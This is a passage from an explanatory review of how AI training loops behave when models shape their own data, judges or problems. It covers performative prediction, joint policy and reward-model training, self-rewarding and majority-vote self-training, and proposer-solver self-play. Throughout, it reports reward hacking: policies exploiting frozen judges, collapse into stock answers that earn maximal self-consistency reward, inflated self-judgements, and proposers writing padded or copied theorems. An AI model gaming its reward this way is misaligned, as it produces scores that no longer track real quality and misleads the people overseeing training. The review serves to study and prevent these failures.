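where p is the model's prediction and q is what he calls a stable signal, a part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model. For a video platform, p could be the predicted watch time and q the quality of the video. The platform shows videos with high predictions more prominently, which raises their actual watch time. Retraining replaces p with a·q + b·p, so it settles only if b lies between −1 and 1.

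Hardt then adds a penalty δ on large predictions. The update becomes

pₜ₊₁ = (a·q + b·pₜ) / (1 + δ)

and it settles whenever |b| < 1 + δ. With b = 2, for example, predictions run away without a penalty, while δ = 4 shrinks the remaining error to 40% of its size each round. This is the pull toward a fixed point that the earlier two-system loops lacked. The penalty changes the final numbers, which come to a·q/(1 + δ − b), but the predictions still rank the videos by quality. For positive feedback, Hardt gets a similar result by rescaling all the predictions to a fixed overall size after each round. If a click is 90% display ranking and 10% quality, he concludes, repeated retraining eventually settles on quality.

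The ranking is sure to be preserved only if the feedback is equally strong for every item. Under Hardt's formula for unequal feedback, the order can change. For example, if two videos have a·q equal to 1 and 0.8, and feedback b of 0.5 and 0.7, their predictions settle at 2 and about 2.67 without a penalty, so the worse video ranks first. With a penalty of δ = 1, they settle at about 0.67 and 0.62, and the better video ranks first again.

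The stable signal also may not be something people want. A misleading title may attract viewers regardless of what the model predicts, and retraining would then settle partly on misleading titles. Hardt proves that a component from outside the loop can survive strong feedback, but someone still has to check that it is the right component.

His analysis also yields a test that can be run after two rounds, before the loop settles. Without a penalty, b is one round's change divided by the previous round's change. In the repair example, the forecast first rises by 10 and then by 5, so b is 0.5 and the stable point must be 10/(1 − 0.5) = 20. The calculation assumes plenty of data and a response that stays the same. If people's reactions change between rounds, the ratio no longer measures b alone.

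### Several models retraining at once

When several models influence the same data, a loop can be unstable even though each model would settle alone, so testing each model separately can miss the problem. Suppose two websites estimate house prices, and each extra dollar in either estimate adds 60 cents to the price at which a house sells. If one website retrains while the other's estimate stays fixed, 60% of any error remains after each round, so the estimate settles. If both retrain at once, a shared error grows by 20% per round, because both estimates now affect the prices on which each website trains.

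*Towards Performatively Stable Equilibria in Decision-Dependent Games for Arbitrary Data Distribution Maps* (2025) defines the fixed point for this setting. A joint decision is a performatively stable equilibrium if no player can do better by changing its own decision, given the data the joint decision produces. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (2022) proves that repeated retraining converges to a unique equilibrium of this kind when ρ, the counterpart of εL/c for a single model, is below 1. If ρ is 1 or more, an equilibrium may not exist.

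The players at this equilibrium treat the data as given. Any of them might gain by accounting for how its own change would alter the data, so the equilibrium is generally not a Nash equilibrium of the full game. The forecasts of 20 and 18 days differ for the same reason.

A weaker kind of stability is easier to reach. An algorithm has no regret if, in the long run, its average loss is no worse than that of the best single decision it could have stuck with. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that if every player uses such an algorithm, the history of their joint decisions, with each round weighted equally, becomes performatively stable in the long run. This applies to a random draw from the history, but not necessarily to the latest models, which may still be cycling. To use this result, engineers would have to keep the models from every round, pick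 a round at random and deploy its models together.

### The self-undermining property

A system can also get worse in use because it has improved in training. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) use "solipsistic" for AI that developers build as though the world would not respond to it. They imagine three competing reservation systems in San Francisco that make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and pricing programs raise prices to match the apparent demand. Every system follows its objective, yet people go without dinner while tables stand empty in restaurants that are officially full.

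Let J_train be a system's performance on historical data, and J_deploy its performance once others have responded to it. The system is self-undermining at its current parameters if

∇J_train · ∇J_deploy < 0

In other words, the small change that improves training performance fastest makes performance in use worse. Trivedi and colleagues give four conditions that lead to this when the others respond strongly enough:

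1. Other actors respond in the way that is best for themselves.
2. Their responses change smoothly as the system changes.
3. If they did not respond, an improvement in training would carry over to use.
4. Their responses harm the system's performance.

The proof adds a direct effect to an indirect one. Suppose a small change to the system would improve its performance in use by 3 if nobody responded, and each unit of response lowers that performance by 2. If the change causes r units of response, the total effect is 3 − 2r, which is negative once r exceeds 1.5.

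The arithmetic is sound, but the result depends heavily on its conditions. The fourth assumes that responses are harmful, and the result then requires them to be large. It doesn't apply to a translation program whose users learn to write sentences that it translates well, because their adaptation helps the program. Trivedi and colleagues also claim that the more aggressively a system exploits old patterns, the faster others make those patterns obsolete. They measure how aggressive the exploitation is by how strongly others respond, so their proposition assumes this link rather than proving it. The further claim that more capable systems provoke sharper shifts also rests on argument and examples.

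A self-undermining loop can still be stable. The repair forecast settles at 20 days, although it is self-undermining between 18 and 20 days, where each round of retraining improves the fit to the existing data but raises the error in use. Below 18 days, a small increase in the forecast improves the fit and lowers the error in use.

One possible remedy is to have the system predict how others will respond. Trivedi and colleagues object that deployment creates situations with no precedent in the data, that people react to the predictions themselves, and that there are too many possible combinations of responses to model. These are good reasons to doubt that a system could foresee how a whole society would react, but they are weaker for a small loop whose engineers control both systems. The correction that Gauthier and colleagues tested predicts how a reward model will respond to retraining,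 and it brought a modest improvement.

Eigenvalues and gradients describe only small changes, and deploying a powerful system may be a large one. Each stable equilibrium has a basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which the loop reaches it. A large enough disturbance can move the loop into another basin, as when the toy writer and judge cross the line s + w = 1. A loop can therefore recover from every small disturbance in testing and still end up at a worse equilibrium after a large one. Trivedi and colleagues define the risk of moving between basins as the welfare at the old equilibrium minus the welfare at the new one.

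## What happens when a model and its judge are trained together?

Joint training can stop the policy from exploiting the judge when a fixed source supplies correct labels for the judge. If the models generate the labels themselves, accuracy often rises for a while and then falls, even as the scores keep rising.

### One round of joint training

*Cooper* trains a policy to solve mathematics problems and, at the same time, a reward model to score its solutions. Every problem comes with a reference answer. One round has six steps:

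1. The policy writes 16 solutions to each problem in a batch.
2. The reward model reads the problem, the reference answer and each solution, and gives the solution a score between 0 and 1.
3. A fixed program, Math-Verify, looks for solutions whose final answer matches the reference. One of these, picked at random, becomes the positive example.
4. A helper language model rewrites the positive example so that it reaches a wrong answer, and tries again if the program still finds a match. The result is the negative example.
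5. The training procedure updates the policy using the reward model's scores.
6. It then updates the reward model using the positive and negative examples.

Only relative scores affect the policy. A solution's advantage is its score minus the average score for that problem, divided by the standard deviation. If four solutions score 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, their advantages are about 1.3, 0.6, −0.6 and −1.3. The update makes solutions with positive advantages more likely. A KL penalty limits the change, because it penalises the policy for moving away from a reference model's output probabilities. If the solution with a score of 0.9 is wrong but overrated, the update reinforces it more strongly than any correct solution.

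The reward model's update minimises

−log σ(R₊ − R₋)

where R₊ and R₋ are its raw scores for the positive and negative examples, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). This loss is 0.69 when both examples get the same score and 0.05 when the positive one leads by 3. The positive examples are the policy's own latest solutions, so the reward model keeps learning about the kind of text it has to score.

### Why joint training worked in Cooper

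The *Cooper* experiments compared this procedure with training against a frozen reward model. The researchers tested a policy with 1.5 billion parameters on five mathematics benchmarks. On one of them, the 500-problem MATH500, accuracy with the frozen reward model began to fall at about step 120, dropping from 58% to below 52% just as the training reward jumped to nearly 1. Accuracy probably kept falling, because it ended at 29.7%, compared with 54.6% before training. With joint updates, the average reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy reached 58.05%. A second policy, from the Llama family, ended at 20.7% on MATH500 with the frozen reward model and 34.9% with joint updates.

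In *Cooper*, the labels come from a program that compares solutions with reference answers, and neither model can change the program or the answers. The policy writes the positive examples but does not determine whether they count as correct. *Cooper* therefore does not show that a judge only has to keep learning.

The anchor, Math-Verify, sometimes rejects correct solutions. In a test on 1,098 solutions, it accepted 360, of which 345 were correct. It also rejected 204 correct solutions, 28% of all its rejections, often because it could not read an answer in an unusual format. *Cooper* therefore relies on the program's acceptances to find positive examples. The negative examples are less reliable because they depend on its rejections. The error rate should be lower in training, though, because the helper model's task is to write a wrong answer. The reward model's accuracy on a separate benchmark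 stayed near 89.7% throughout training, so the errors didn't build up noticeably.

A policy trained only on the program's verdicts, with no reward model, reached 57.55%. Joint training therefore added only half a percentage point, and the average gain across all five benchmarks was about the same. No run updated the reward model on its own judgements, so the experiment can't show whether joint updates would help without correct labels.

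### One model in both roles

Many tasks have no reference answers, and hiring people to label every new batch is expensive. One response is the self-rewarding language model, introduced by Yuan and colleagues in 2024, which writes answers, judges them and learns from its own judgements.

The risk is that the model reinforces its own mistakes. Suppose a model has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia. It answers "Sydney" and then, judging with the same parameters, marks that answer correct. The update makes "Sydney" more likely and "Canberra" less likely, and the updated model becomes the next judge. The judge rewards a mistake more consistently when the model is more confident in it.

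Asking the judge several times helps little if its errors are correlated. He, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Sci-CoE*, give the variance of the average of M verdicts as

ε(1 − ε)/M · [1 + (M − 1)ρ]

where ε is the error rate of each verdict and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two. With ρ = 0, sixteen verdicts have a sixteenth of the variance of one. With ρ = 0.5, they reduce the variance by less than two independent verdicts would.

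Shared parameters do less harm when judging is much easier than solving. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a puzzle in which a model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. Checking an expression takes only arithmetic, which is much easier than searching for one. The researchers rewarded two models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, according to the models' own verdicts on their solutions. The verdicts became less accurate around step 200, when the policy began to exploit them, but then recovered, and the number of correct solutions kept rising. The smaller model succeeded with only one of two judging instructions. A version with extra training in following instructions succeeded with both, and its accuracy rose from above 60% to above 80%.

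### A verifier whose reward is agreement

Scientific questions are harder to check than arithmetic. In *Sci-CoE*, one model acts as both a solver, which writes solutions, and a verifier, which writes checks. A check is an instruction such as "repeat the calculation backwards". A fixed external model with 235 billion parameters applies each check to each solution and returns 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail.

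Suppose the verifier's only aim is for solutions to pass its checks. Its objective is then to maximise

E[pass(s, v)]

which is the average result over solutions s and checks v. No result exceeds 1, so the average can't exceed 1 either. A check that asks only whether the solution ends with a clearly stated answer passes almost everything and comes close to this maximum. A careful check that fails the 30% of solutions with wrong physics, and no others, scores 0.7. The objective therefore favours the useless check over the accurate one.

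The solver also loses its training signal. Its reward for a solution is the share of checks that the solution passes, so if every check is trivial, every solution earns 1. Both roles then have perfect scores and no incentive to change, as with the toy writer and judge.

The actual experiments use a less crude reward than this simplified objective. Solutions that pass at least 80% of the checks count as correct, and the rest count as incorrect. A check earns the share of incorrect solutions that it fails, but the reward becomes negative if it fails any correct one. A check that passes every solution therefore earns 0, while a check that fails every incorrect solution earns either 1 or −1. The strict check earns more on average only if, more than half the time, it fails no correct solutions. A verifier that can't judge the science well may still do best by asking about the format.

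The experiments partly confirmed this worry. With the agreement reward alone, the verifier's checks fell into a few groups of similar, overly simple ones. *Sci-CoE* counters this by representing each check's meaning as a vector, or list of numbers, and adding two rewards. One favours checks near the average vector, to discourage irrelevant ones, and the other favours checks whose vectors lie in different directions from the average. These rewards make the checks more varied, but checks on different topics can still share an error.

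Accuracy changed much less than the checks did. The table shows the results for a model with 8 billion parameters on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 61.6% |
| Agreement reward, no labelled data | 58.1% |
| 4,000 labelled questions, then agreement reward | 63.1% |
| 4,000 labelled questions, then agreement and variety rewards | 64.1% |

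The last two rows differ by only two questions, while the labelled first stage made a difference of ten. On this evidence, a small amount of correct data at the start mattered more than the design of the agreement reward.

In another run, the model carried out its own checks instead of sending them to the external model. It scored 59.6%, lower than before training, which fits the worry about shared errors. But when the external model judged the solutions directly, without any written checks, the score was even lower, at 58.1%, so using a separate judge was not enough to prevent a decline.

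### A writer and a judge that never train

A judge's scores can also diverge from quality when no parameters change. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) used separate instructions to make one language model act as both author and judge in revising 23 college application essays. In each of five rounds, the judge scored the essay from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements, and the author rewrote it. Both roles read the essays and feedback from earlier rounds, so each could affect the other. Three people also graded each version by the same criteria, without seeing the earlier ones.

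With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge's scores rose and stayed high, while the human scores fell in the last round. The judge and the human graders agreed that grammar and punctuation kept improving. The human scores for depth, detail and style levelled off after one round or fell toward the end.

Shared parameters can't fully explain this gap, because the same model's scores stayed close to the human ones when it scored each essay without the history. The gap also became statistically insignificant when the author and the judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds. When they saw the same number, the gap was larger with three rounds than with one. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads both roles to misread the criteria in the same way. If the judge were instead giving credit for following its own advice, its scores should also have been too high when it saw more of the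 history than the author did. There was no significant gap in that case, but with only 23 essays in each setting, a small effect could have gone unnoticed.

GPT-4 also gave inflated scores as a judge, but the human scores rose in the later rounds too. A comparison of two models, both now old, can't establish that the problem disappears as models improve. Training experiments with newer models have used a much simpler judge, a vote among the model's own answers.

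### Self-training on majority votes

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a model with 7 billion parameters attempt each mathematics problem 32 times. The most common final answer became the label. Solutions that reached this answer earned a reward of 1, and all others earned 0. Suppose 14 of the 32 solutions give the answer 12, and 10 give the correct answer, 15. The update then makes 12 more likely and 15 less likely. Because the votes come from the current model, every update to the model also changes its judge.

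This worked surprisingly well at first. On two training sets, the model nearly matched the results of training on the true answers, and its accuracy on new problems peaked at roughly double its original level. On DAPO, a harder set of about 17,000 competition problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about 75% of the final accuracy from training on true answers. It then fell sharply, while the reward and the KL divergence from the original model suddenly rose.

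After this collapse, the model wrote essentially random text followed by a stock final answer that hardly depended on the problem. This policy is optimal for the reward because if a model gives the same answer to every problem, its answers always match, and it earns the maximum reward without solving anything.

Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to avoid the collapse. They could stop at the peak, which they located with a labelled sample of 1% of the training problems. They could take all the labels from the original model's votes, so the labels stayed fixed. Or they could train on the easiest third of the problems, which prevented the collapse even over three passes through the data. They could identify easy problems from the share of votes for the most common answer alone, so this method needed no true labels.

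### How far can training without labels go?

He, Zuo and colleagues tested whether better settings could prevent the collapse. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on DAPO, using five rewards based on the model's own votes or confidence. For each reward, they tuned settings such as the batch size, the KL penalty and the number of solutions per problem. Nearly every setting eventually led to a decline. Even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

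How the model failed depended on the reward. Rewarding the probability of the whole solution led to very short answers, because each additional word lowers that probability. Rewarding low average uncertainty led to repetition, because a model can predict repeated text with great confidence. Performance declined more slowly when the reward came from majority voting.

Their mathematical account explains why the reward can't correct a confident mistake. Let p be the probability that the model gives its majority answer to a problem, and β the weight of the KL penalty. If the model optimised the reward fully in each round, with the penalty measured from the previous round's model, the new probability would be

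p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1, an answer's probability rises from 40% to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. Actual updates move it in the same direction, but only part of the way. The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct, so the probability of any answer that keeps winning the vote approaches 1. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains a similar result for the model's most likely answer.

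Training therefore strengthens the preferences the model already has. He, Zuo and colleagues checked this by training separately on each of 25 problems with one of the confidence rewards. In 22 cases the model became more confident in its original answer, whether that answer was right or wrong. It switched from a wrong answer to a right one in two cases and from right to wrong in one.

On this account, the outcome depends heavily on how often the starting model's confident answers are correct, which is related to its overall accuracy but not the same thing. He, Zuo and colleagues measured how many training steps it took for a model to collapse, meaning that fewer than 1% of its rewards were accurate. Seven models from three families took between 14 and 195 steps under settings chosen to speed up the collapse. Models that took longer also tended to gain more from ordinary training on true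 answers. Seven models are too few for a precise rule, but the time to collapse could be used to test a starting model with little compute.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) also found that results vary with the model. Under prolonged training on majority votes or on confidence, every model tested failed except one specialised in mathematics. That model stayed stable when trained on majority votes, but its training on confidence collapsed after about 200 steps.

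### When wrong votes cancel out

Training can raise a model's accuracy above the accuracy of its original majority votes, which would be impossible if training only sharpened each answer separately. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which the average accuracy of single answers after training was higher than the accuracy of the original model's votes. He, Zuo and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems for which the majority vote was almost always wrong, and it still improved on other problems.

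Wilson and colleagues explain this by the fact that a model learns from many problems at once. Each problem contributes a gradient, a direction in which to change the shared parameters, and the update follows the sum of these gradients. In their measurements, a problem's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. A single wrong label therefore does little damage, and the harm depends on whether the errors from many wrong labels add up.

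Suppose 64 labels in a batch are wrong, and each adds an error of the same size to the gradient. The sum of these errors is about 8 times as long as a single error if they point in unrelated directions, and 64 times as long if they all point the same way. The correct parts of the gradients share a direction, so in a large batch they outweigh unrelated errors.

Wilson and colleagues tested this by scoring the same set of solutions with different rewards. They then estimated how closely the expected update under each reward matched the expected update under true labels. A value of 1 means the two updates have the same direction, 0 means their directions are unrelated, and −1 means they are opposite. Sampling error can push an estimate slightly above 1.

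| Reward | Wrong rewards | Match with the correct update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| True labels, some flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| True labels, some flipped by length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| True labels, more flipped by length | 31.4% | −0.129 |
| Learned reward model | not applicable | 0.982 |
| Length of the solution | not applicable | −0.415 |

Flipping by length marked the longest correct solutions wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right. It did far more damage than random flips at the same error rate, because it pushed the model in the same direction on every problem. A judge that always prefers a certain style has this kind of bias. The learned reward model fell only slightly short of a perfect match, but a small shared bias can build up over many updates.

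This is good evidence that a high error rate alone isn't enough to make self-training fail, but it doesn't rule out a later collapse. The training runs lasted only 20 steps, or about 5,000 problems, and over the nine steps compared, errors accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. Training on true labels also worked better, raising the accuracy of a 64-answer vote on MATH500 by about 10 percentage points, compared with about 3 for training on majority votes. For single answers, the gains were closer, at 26 points with true labels and 24 with majority votes. So majority votes mainly taught the model to give its usual answer more reliably.

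The two sets of findings could be consistent if errors are scattered across problems at first and become shared later. The extreme case of a shared error is a model giving the same stock answer to every problem. Batch size may also matter. Wilson and colleagues found that the shared correct direction began to dominate at around 40 to 50 problems per batch, while Shafayat and colleagues used only 16 per update. But the two groups also used different models, and neither tested this explanation.

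The two teams disagree more directly about fixed labels. Shafayat and colleagues found that labels from the original model's votes gave similar accuracy with much more stable training. Wilson and colleagues found that such labels were nearly as accurate as fresh votes but delivered far less of the correct update. Both results may hold, because the first concerns accuracy over a long run and the second concerns individual updates. A model could learn less from fixed labels at each step, and training on them could still be safer over many steps.

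## What happens when one model sets the problems another learns from?

In proposer-solver self-play, one model writes problems and another learns by solving them. The proposer's reward depends on how well the solver does, so each model shapes what the other learns next. The loop never runs out of problems, but it can fail because the problems have no correct answer or because solving them teaches the solver nothing useful.

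### How Absolute Zero works

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a single language model as both proposer and solver without any human-written problems. Each task consists of a short Python program, an input and an output. The proposer writes the program and the input, and Python runs the program to get the output. The solver sees two of the three parts and has to supply the third. If the program doubles a number and adds 3, the solver may have to predict that the input 5 gives 13, or find an input that gives 13. In another type of task, it has to write the program from a description and several examples. Python checks every answer, so the solver's reward is grounded, meaning that it depends on whether the answer is correct.

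Each task must pass a filter before it enters training. The filter runs the task's program twice in Python and rejects the task if either run fails or the two outputs differ. It also rejects programs that use certain risky packages.

The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on s, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

1 − s if 0 < s < 1

0 if s = 0 or s = 1

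A task that the solver always or never solves earns nothing. Among the rest, harder tasks earn more.

The loop started from one program that returns its input unchanged. Training raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average on coding and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4. Most of the gain was in mathematics, even though the model was trained only on programs.

The proposer's reward contributed surprisingly little. In a test on a general model of the same size, the average score was 46.8 with the full method and 45.4 when only the solver role was trained. It was lower still, at 43.8, when the proposer wasn't shown earlier tasks or told to write something different. In this system, a varied supply of valid tasks seems to have mattered more than training the proposer to aim at the right difficulty.

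### Why a reward for difficulty invites useless difficulty

Suppose the solver makes eight attempts at a task and each succeeds with probability p. The proposer's expected reward is then

(1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸

The second term is there because the proposer gets no reward for a task if all eight attempts fail. The expected reward is highest at p ≈ 0.26, when the solver gets a task right about a quarter of the time.

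The formula doesn't account for why the solver fails the other three quarters. A program that requires a new idea gets the same reward as one that requires forty lines of pointless arithmetic, if they have the same p. Adding arithmetic is usually easier than finding a new idea, so training can drift toward programs padded with arithmetic.

The reward can also favour tasks that have no stable answer. If a program prints the result of a coin toss, a solver that guesses will match the recorded output about half the time, and the proposer will earn about 0.5. Running the program twice to check that the outputs match won't always exclude it, because two tosses agree half the time. This check is much more likely to reject a program that prints a long random number.

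### What happens without the gate?

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) varied the gate and the rewards separately. They trained one model with 4 billion parameters in both roles, on predicting what a Python program prints. With the gate on, a program entered the training pool only if it ran without errors and gave the same output twice. With the gate off, any response in a readable format could enter.

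The solver was rewarded either for matching Python's output (a grounded reward) or for agreeing with the model's other answers (a self-consistency reward). The proposer's reward was 1 minus the solver's accuracy over eight new attempts. That accuracy was measured against Python's output for a grounded proposer, and against the output the proposer itself had given for an ungrounded one.

Pu and colleagues ran seven combinations on the coding task, then repeated all seven on an artificial language with 15 operators, in which every valid expression returns a single integer. The table shows the final accuracy.

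| Proposer | Solver | Gate | Coding | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Grounded | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Grounded | Self-consistency | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Ungrounded | Self-consistency | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Grounded | Grounded | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Ungrounded | Grounded | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Grounded | Self-consistency | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Ungrounded | Self-consistency | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

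Before training, accuracy was about 0.14 on coding and 0.53 on the artificial language. On coding, accuracy rose in every run with the gate and ended far below its starting point in every run without it.

With the self-consistency reward, one of these failures occurs when the solver repeats the same wrong answer. The solver answers each problem n = 16 times, and an answer that appears k times receives a reward of k/n. Suppose the correct output is 13. If ten answers are 13 and the other six are all different, each correct answer receives 10/16 = 0.625 and each wrong one receives 1/16 ≈ 0.06, so the reward favours the correct answer. But if all sixteen answers are 7, each receives 16/16 = 1, the highest possible reward, even though accuracy is zero.

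Training then does nothing to move the solver out of this state, because only relative scores affect the update and all sixteen are equal. Pu and colleagues measured the problem as the average reward minus the true accuracy. In both ungated self-consistency runs on coding, this gap reached about 1 within roughly 200 steps, which means the solver's answers agreed with each other almost perfectly and were almost always wrong.

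Grounded solvers failed on coding for a different reason. Without the gate, the proposer wrote programs whose output depended on side effects, on how the computer displays decimals or on Python's random hashing, which can give the same text a different number in each run. A solver can't learn to predict such a number, and comparing its prediction with one recorded output gives it no useful feedback. The proposer's reward made this worse because, unlike in *Absolute Zero*, a task the solver never solved earned the full reward of 1.

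The artificial language can't produce ambiguous outputs, so a grounded reward there always measures correctness. This is why the two grounded solvers without a gate stayed near their starting accuracy. They didn't clearly learn anything, but the test, with 150 expressions, was too small to be sure. Its standard error was about four percentage points, so one ungated run's accuracy of 0.58 is hard to distinguish from the gated runs' 0.60 to 0.63.

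### Can a better-informed proposer make things worse?

With the gate off and the solver rewarded for self-consistency, the coding run with a grounded proposer collapsed in fewer steps than the run with an ungrounded one. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They attribute it to the grounded proposer concentrating on clean, well-structured programs. The solver's answers converge more easily for such programs, and its reward doesn't depend on whether those answers are correct. Python's output affects the proposer's reward but not the solver's, so it makes the solver's answers agree sooner without correcting them.

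The explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't isolate it. It also fits poorly with the same work's claim that agreement is easiest to reach on ambiguous programs. On the artificial language, the run with the grounded proposer ended at 0.38 and the run with the ungrounded proposer at 0.18, so better information did not worsen the final result there. With the gate on, the same grounded proposer and self-consistent solver reached 0.67 on coding. The finding is best read as a warning about grounding only one of the two roles rather than as a general law.

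### How much leakage can a loop tolerate?

Real filters make mistakes. To imitate this, Pu and colleagues gave each program that failed the gate a probability ε, the leak rate, of being admitted anyway. Both roles were ungrounded in these runs.

- **ε = 0.05:** the gap between reward and accuracy in training jumped from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on new output-prediction problems hardly moved, from 0.674 to 0.668.
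- **ε = 0.20:** accuracy on new problems was still 0.651.
- **ε = 0.40:** it had collapsed to 0.004. A broader average over several kinds of test stood at 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313.
- **ε = 0.70:** the broader average also fell below its starting value, from 0.316 to 0.305.

Anyone watching only the broader average would have missed the collapse at 0.40. The training gap gave a much earlier warning, but computing it requires the correct answers, which a loop built on self-consistency usually lacks.

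The share of bad data in the pool also depends on how many of the proposer's programs fail the gate, not just on the leak rate ε. If half of them fail and ε = 0.05, about 5% of the admitted programs are bad. If 90% fail, the same leak rate makes about 31% of them bad. The share of bad data can therefore rise as the proposer changes, even if the leak rate stays fixed, and the loop could amplify its own errors this way. Theory for fixed sets of tasks doesn't account for that feedback. Pu and colleagues cite a result that training on a noisy check would become harmful only if the check were worse than useless, and their own gate remained informative at every leak rate below 1.

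Another run kept the gate strict for 150 steps and then switched to ε = 0.05. By step 500 its accuracy was 0.481, compared with 0.686 for a run that stayed strict. Oddly, it also did much worse than the run that had the same leak from the beginning. Chance differences between runs may explain some of this, so the exact thresholds deserve little weight.

A strict gate can prevent collapse without sustaining progress. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's outputs entered the pool, and the grounded run stopped improving after about 440 steps. Sustaining progress is the harder problem, and the theorem-proving experiments address it.

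### Useless problems with correct answers

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) aimed to prove as many theorems as possible from a fixed set of 3,323, using a 7-billion-parameter model. The proofs were written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check them, so a wrong proof received no reward, however convincing it looked.

For each theorem that the solver hasn't yet proved, a proposer writes a related but simpler one. The solver tries both eight times. A third copy of the model, the Guide, reads the new theorem and scores its relevance and clarity. The proposer's reward is

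R = R_solve × R_guide

R_solve is 1 minus the share of successful attempts, but it is zero if no attempt succeeds or if the theorem is among the easiest 30% in its batch. R_guide gives up to five points for relevance, up to two for a simple conclusion and one for having no redundant assumptions, but it is zero if the conclusion is very complicated. Because the two parts are multiplied together, the proposer can't make up for a theorem's irrelevance by making it harder.

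Without the Guide, over 80% of the generated theorems eventually had conclusions made of alternatives joined by "or", compared with under 10% of the original theorems. Their conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the original length. A likely reason is that proving "A or B or C" requires proving only one part. The proposer can add clauses until the solver struggles to find the provable one, without adding any mathematics worth learning.

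Without a Guide, the proposer supplied far more solvable problems, but the solver proved fewer of the original theorems. Bailey and colleagues fitted curves to estimate where each method would level off, and got 67.1% with the Guide and 65.5% without it. They advise caution about differences below 1.1%, so the Guide's benefit looks real but small. The full method's estimated ceiling was 7% higher than their best reinforcement-learning baseline's, which trained only on the original theorems. After 6.3 million generated outputs, the small model had proved more of the theorems than a 671-billion-parameter model from the same family with four attempts at each.

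Freezing the proposer prevents it from learning to write useless theorems. This worked better than the baseline but worse than training the proposer, with or without a Guide, because the solver soon mastered the theorems the frozen proposer could write and had little left to practise on. Even a proposer that drifted into long "or" statements was more useful than one that never changed. The drift wasted practice, but the proof checker prevented it from teaching the solver false mathematics.

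The researchers looked for flaws in the theorems generated during a long trial run, then told the Guide to mark down theorems with those flaws. Its rubric lists unrelated "or" clauses, so the low share of such clauses under the Guide is weak evidence that a model can recognise useless problems unaided. The increase in proved theorems is better evidence, because the Guide doesn't decide whether a proof is correct.

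### When the solver loses variety

A solver can also undermine its proposer's training. If the solver writes nearly the same proof in all eight attempts at a theorem, the attempts tend to succeed or fail together, so s, the fraction that succeed, is usually 0 or 1. The proposer gets no reward in either case, so its rewards don't indicate which theorems were close to the right difficulty.

When Bailey and colleagues trained the solver with CISPO, a common reinforcement learning method that compares the attempts at each problem with one another, the solver's entropy, a measure of the variety in its outputs, fell quickly. The proposer stopped learning, and the whole system levelled off at the same point as CISPO without self-play. Their main runs used a simpler method, which trained the solver only on correct proofs of problems it got right at most half the time. The solver's entropy stayed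 stable and the proposer kept learning. A varied supply of new problems may in turn help keep the solver's outputs varied, so variety in the problems and in the outputs can support each other or decline together.

### Rewarding the proposer for where it moves the solver

The Guide judges a problem by reading it. *CompassPlay* (2026) estimates instead what training on the problem would do to the solver. Let g be the gradient from the new problem and h the gradient from a set of reference problems that represent the desired skill. For a small training step of size η, the error on the reference problems falls by approximately

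η⟨g, h⟩

where ⟨g, h⟩ is the inner product, which is large when both gradients are long and point the same way. The method's reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

⟨g, h⟩ / (‖g‖ · ‖h‖)

With h = (1, 0), the gradients (3, 4) and (6, 8) have inner products with h of 3 and 6, but both have a cosine of 0.6 with h. The proposer therefore can't raise its reward just by writing problems that produce longer gradients. Only problems that the solver sometimes gets right are eligible.

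In coding self-play, the new reward beat the difficulty reward from *Absolute Zero* by 1.5 percentage points on coding benchmarks and 2.7 on mathematics, averaged over three runs each. The coding result is more reliable because the mathematics scores varied by 2.9 points between runs and the 32 reference problems were mathematics problems. The new reward also takes longer to compute, and after 69 hours of processor time its lead was only 1.0 point on coding and 0.7 on mathematics.

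In Lean, the method produced a new form of reward hacking. The reference for each new theorem was the proof of an existing one, which the proposer could see in its instructions. Copying that theorem was an easy way to get a matching gradient. By round 75, 96% of the eligible theorems were near copies, and many differed only in their names. Multiplying the reward by a measure of each new theorem's difference from the existing one kept the share of copies below 0.5% from round 60 on.

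With this correction, the system proved as many theorems in 93 rounds as it had in 150 with the difficulty reward, and used 40% less processor time. By round 150 the totals were close, at 2,031 of the 3,323 theorems with the correction and 2,010 with the difficulty reward, and each method had only one run. *CompassPlay* is therefore better evidence that the system learns faster than that it can eventually prove more theorems. A reward closer to the real goal helped, but the proposer still exploited a shortcut that the reward left open.

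### Loops that supply their own answers

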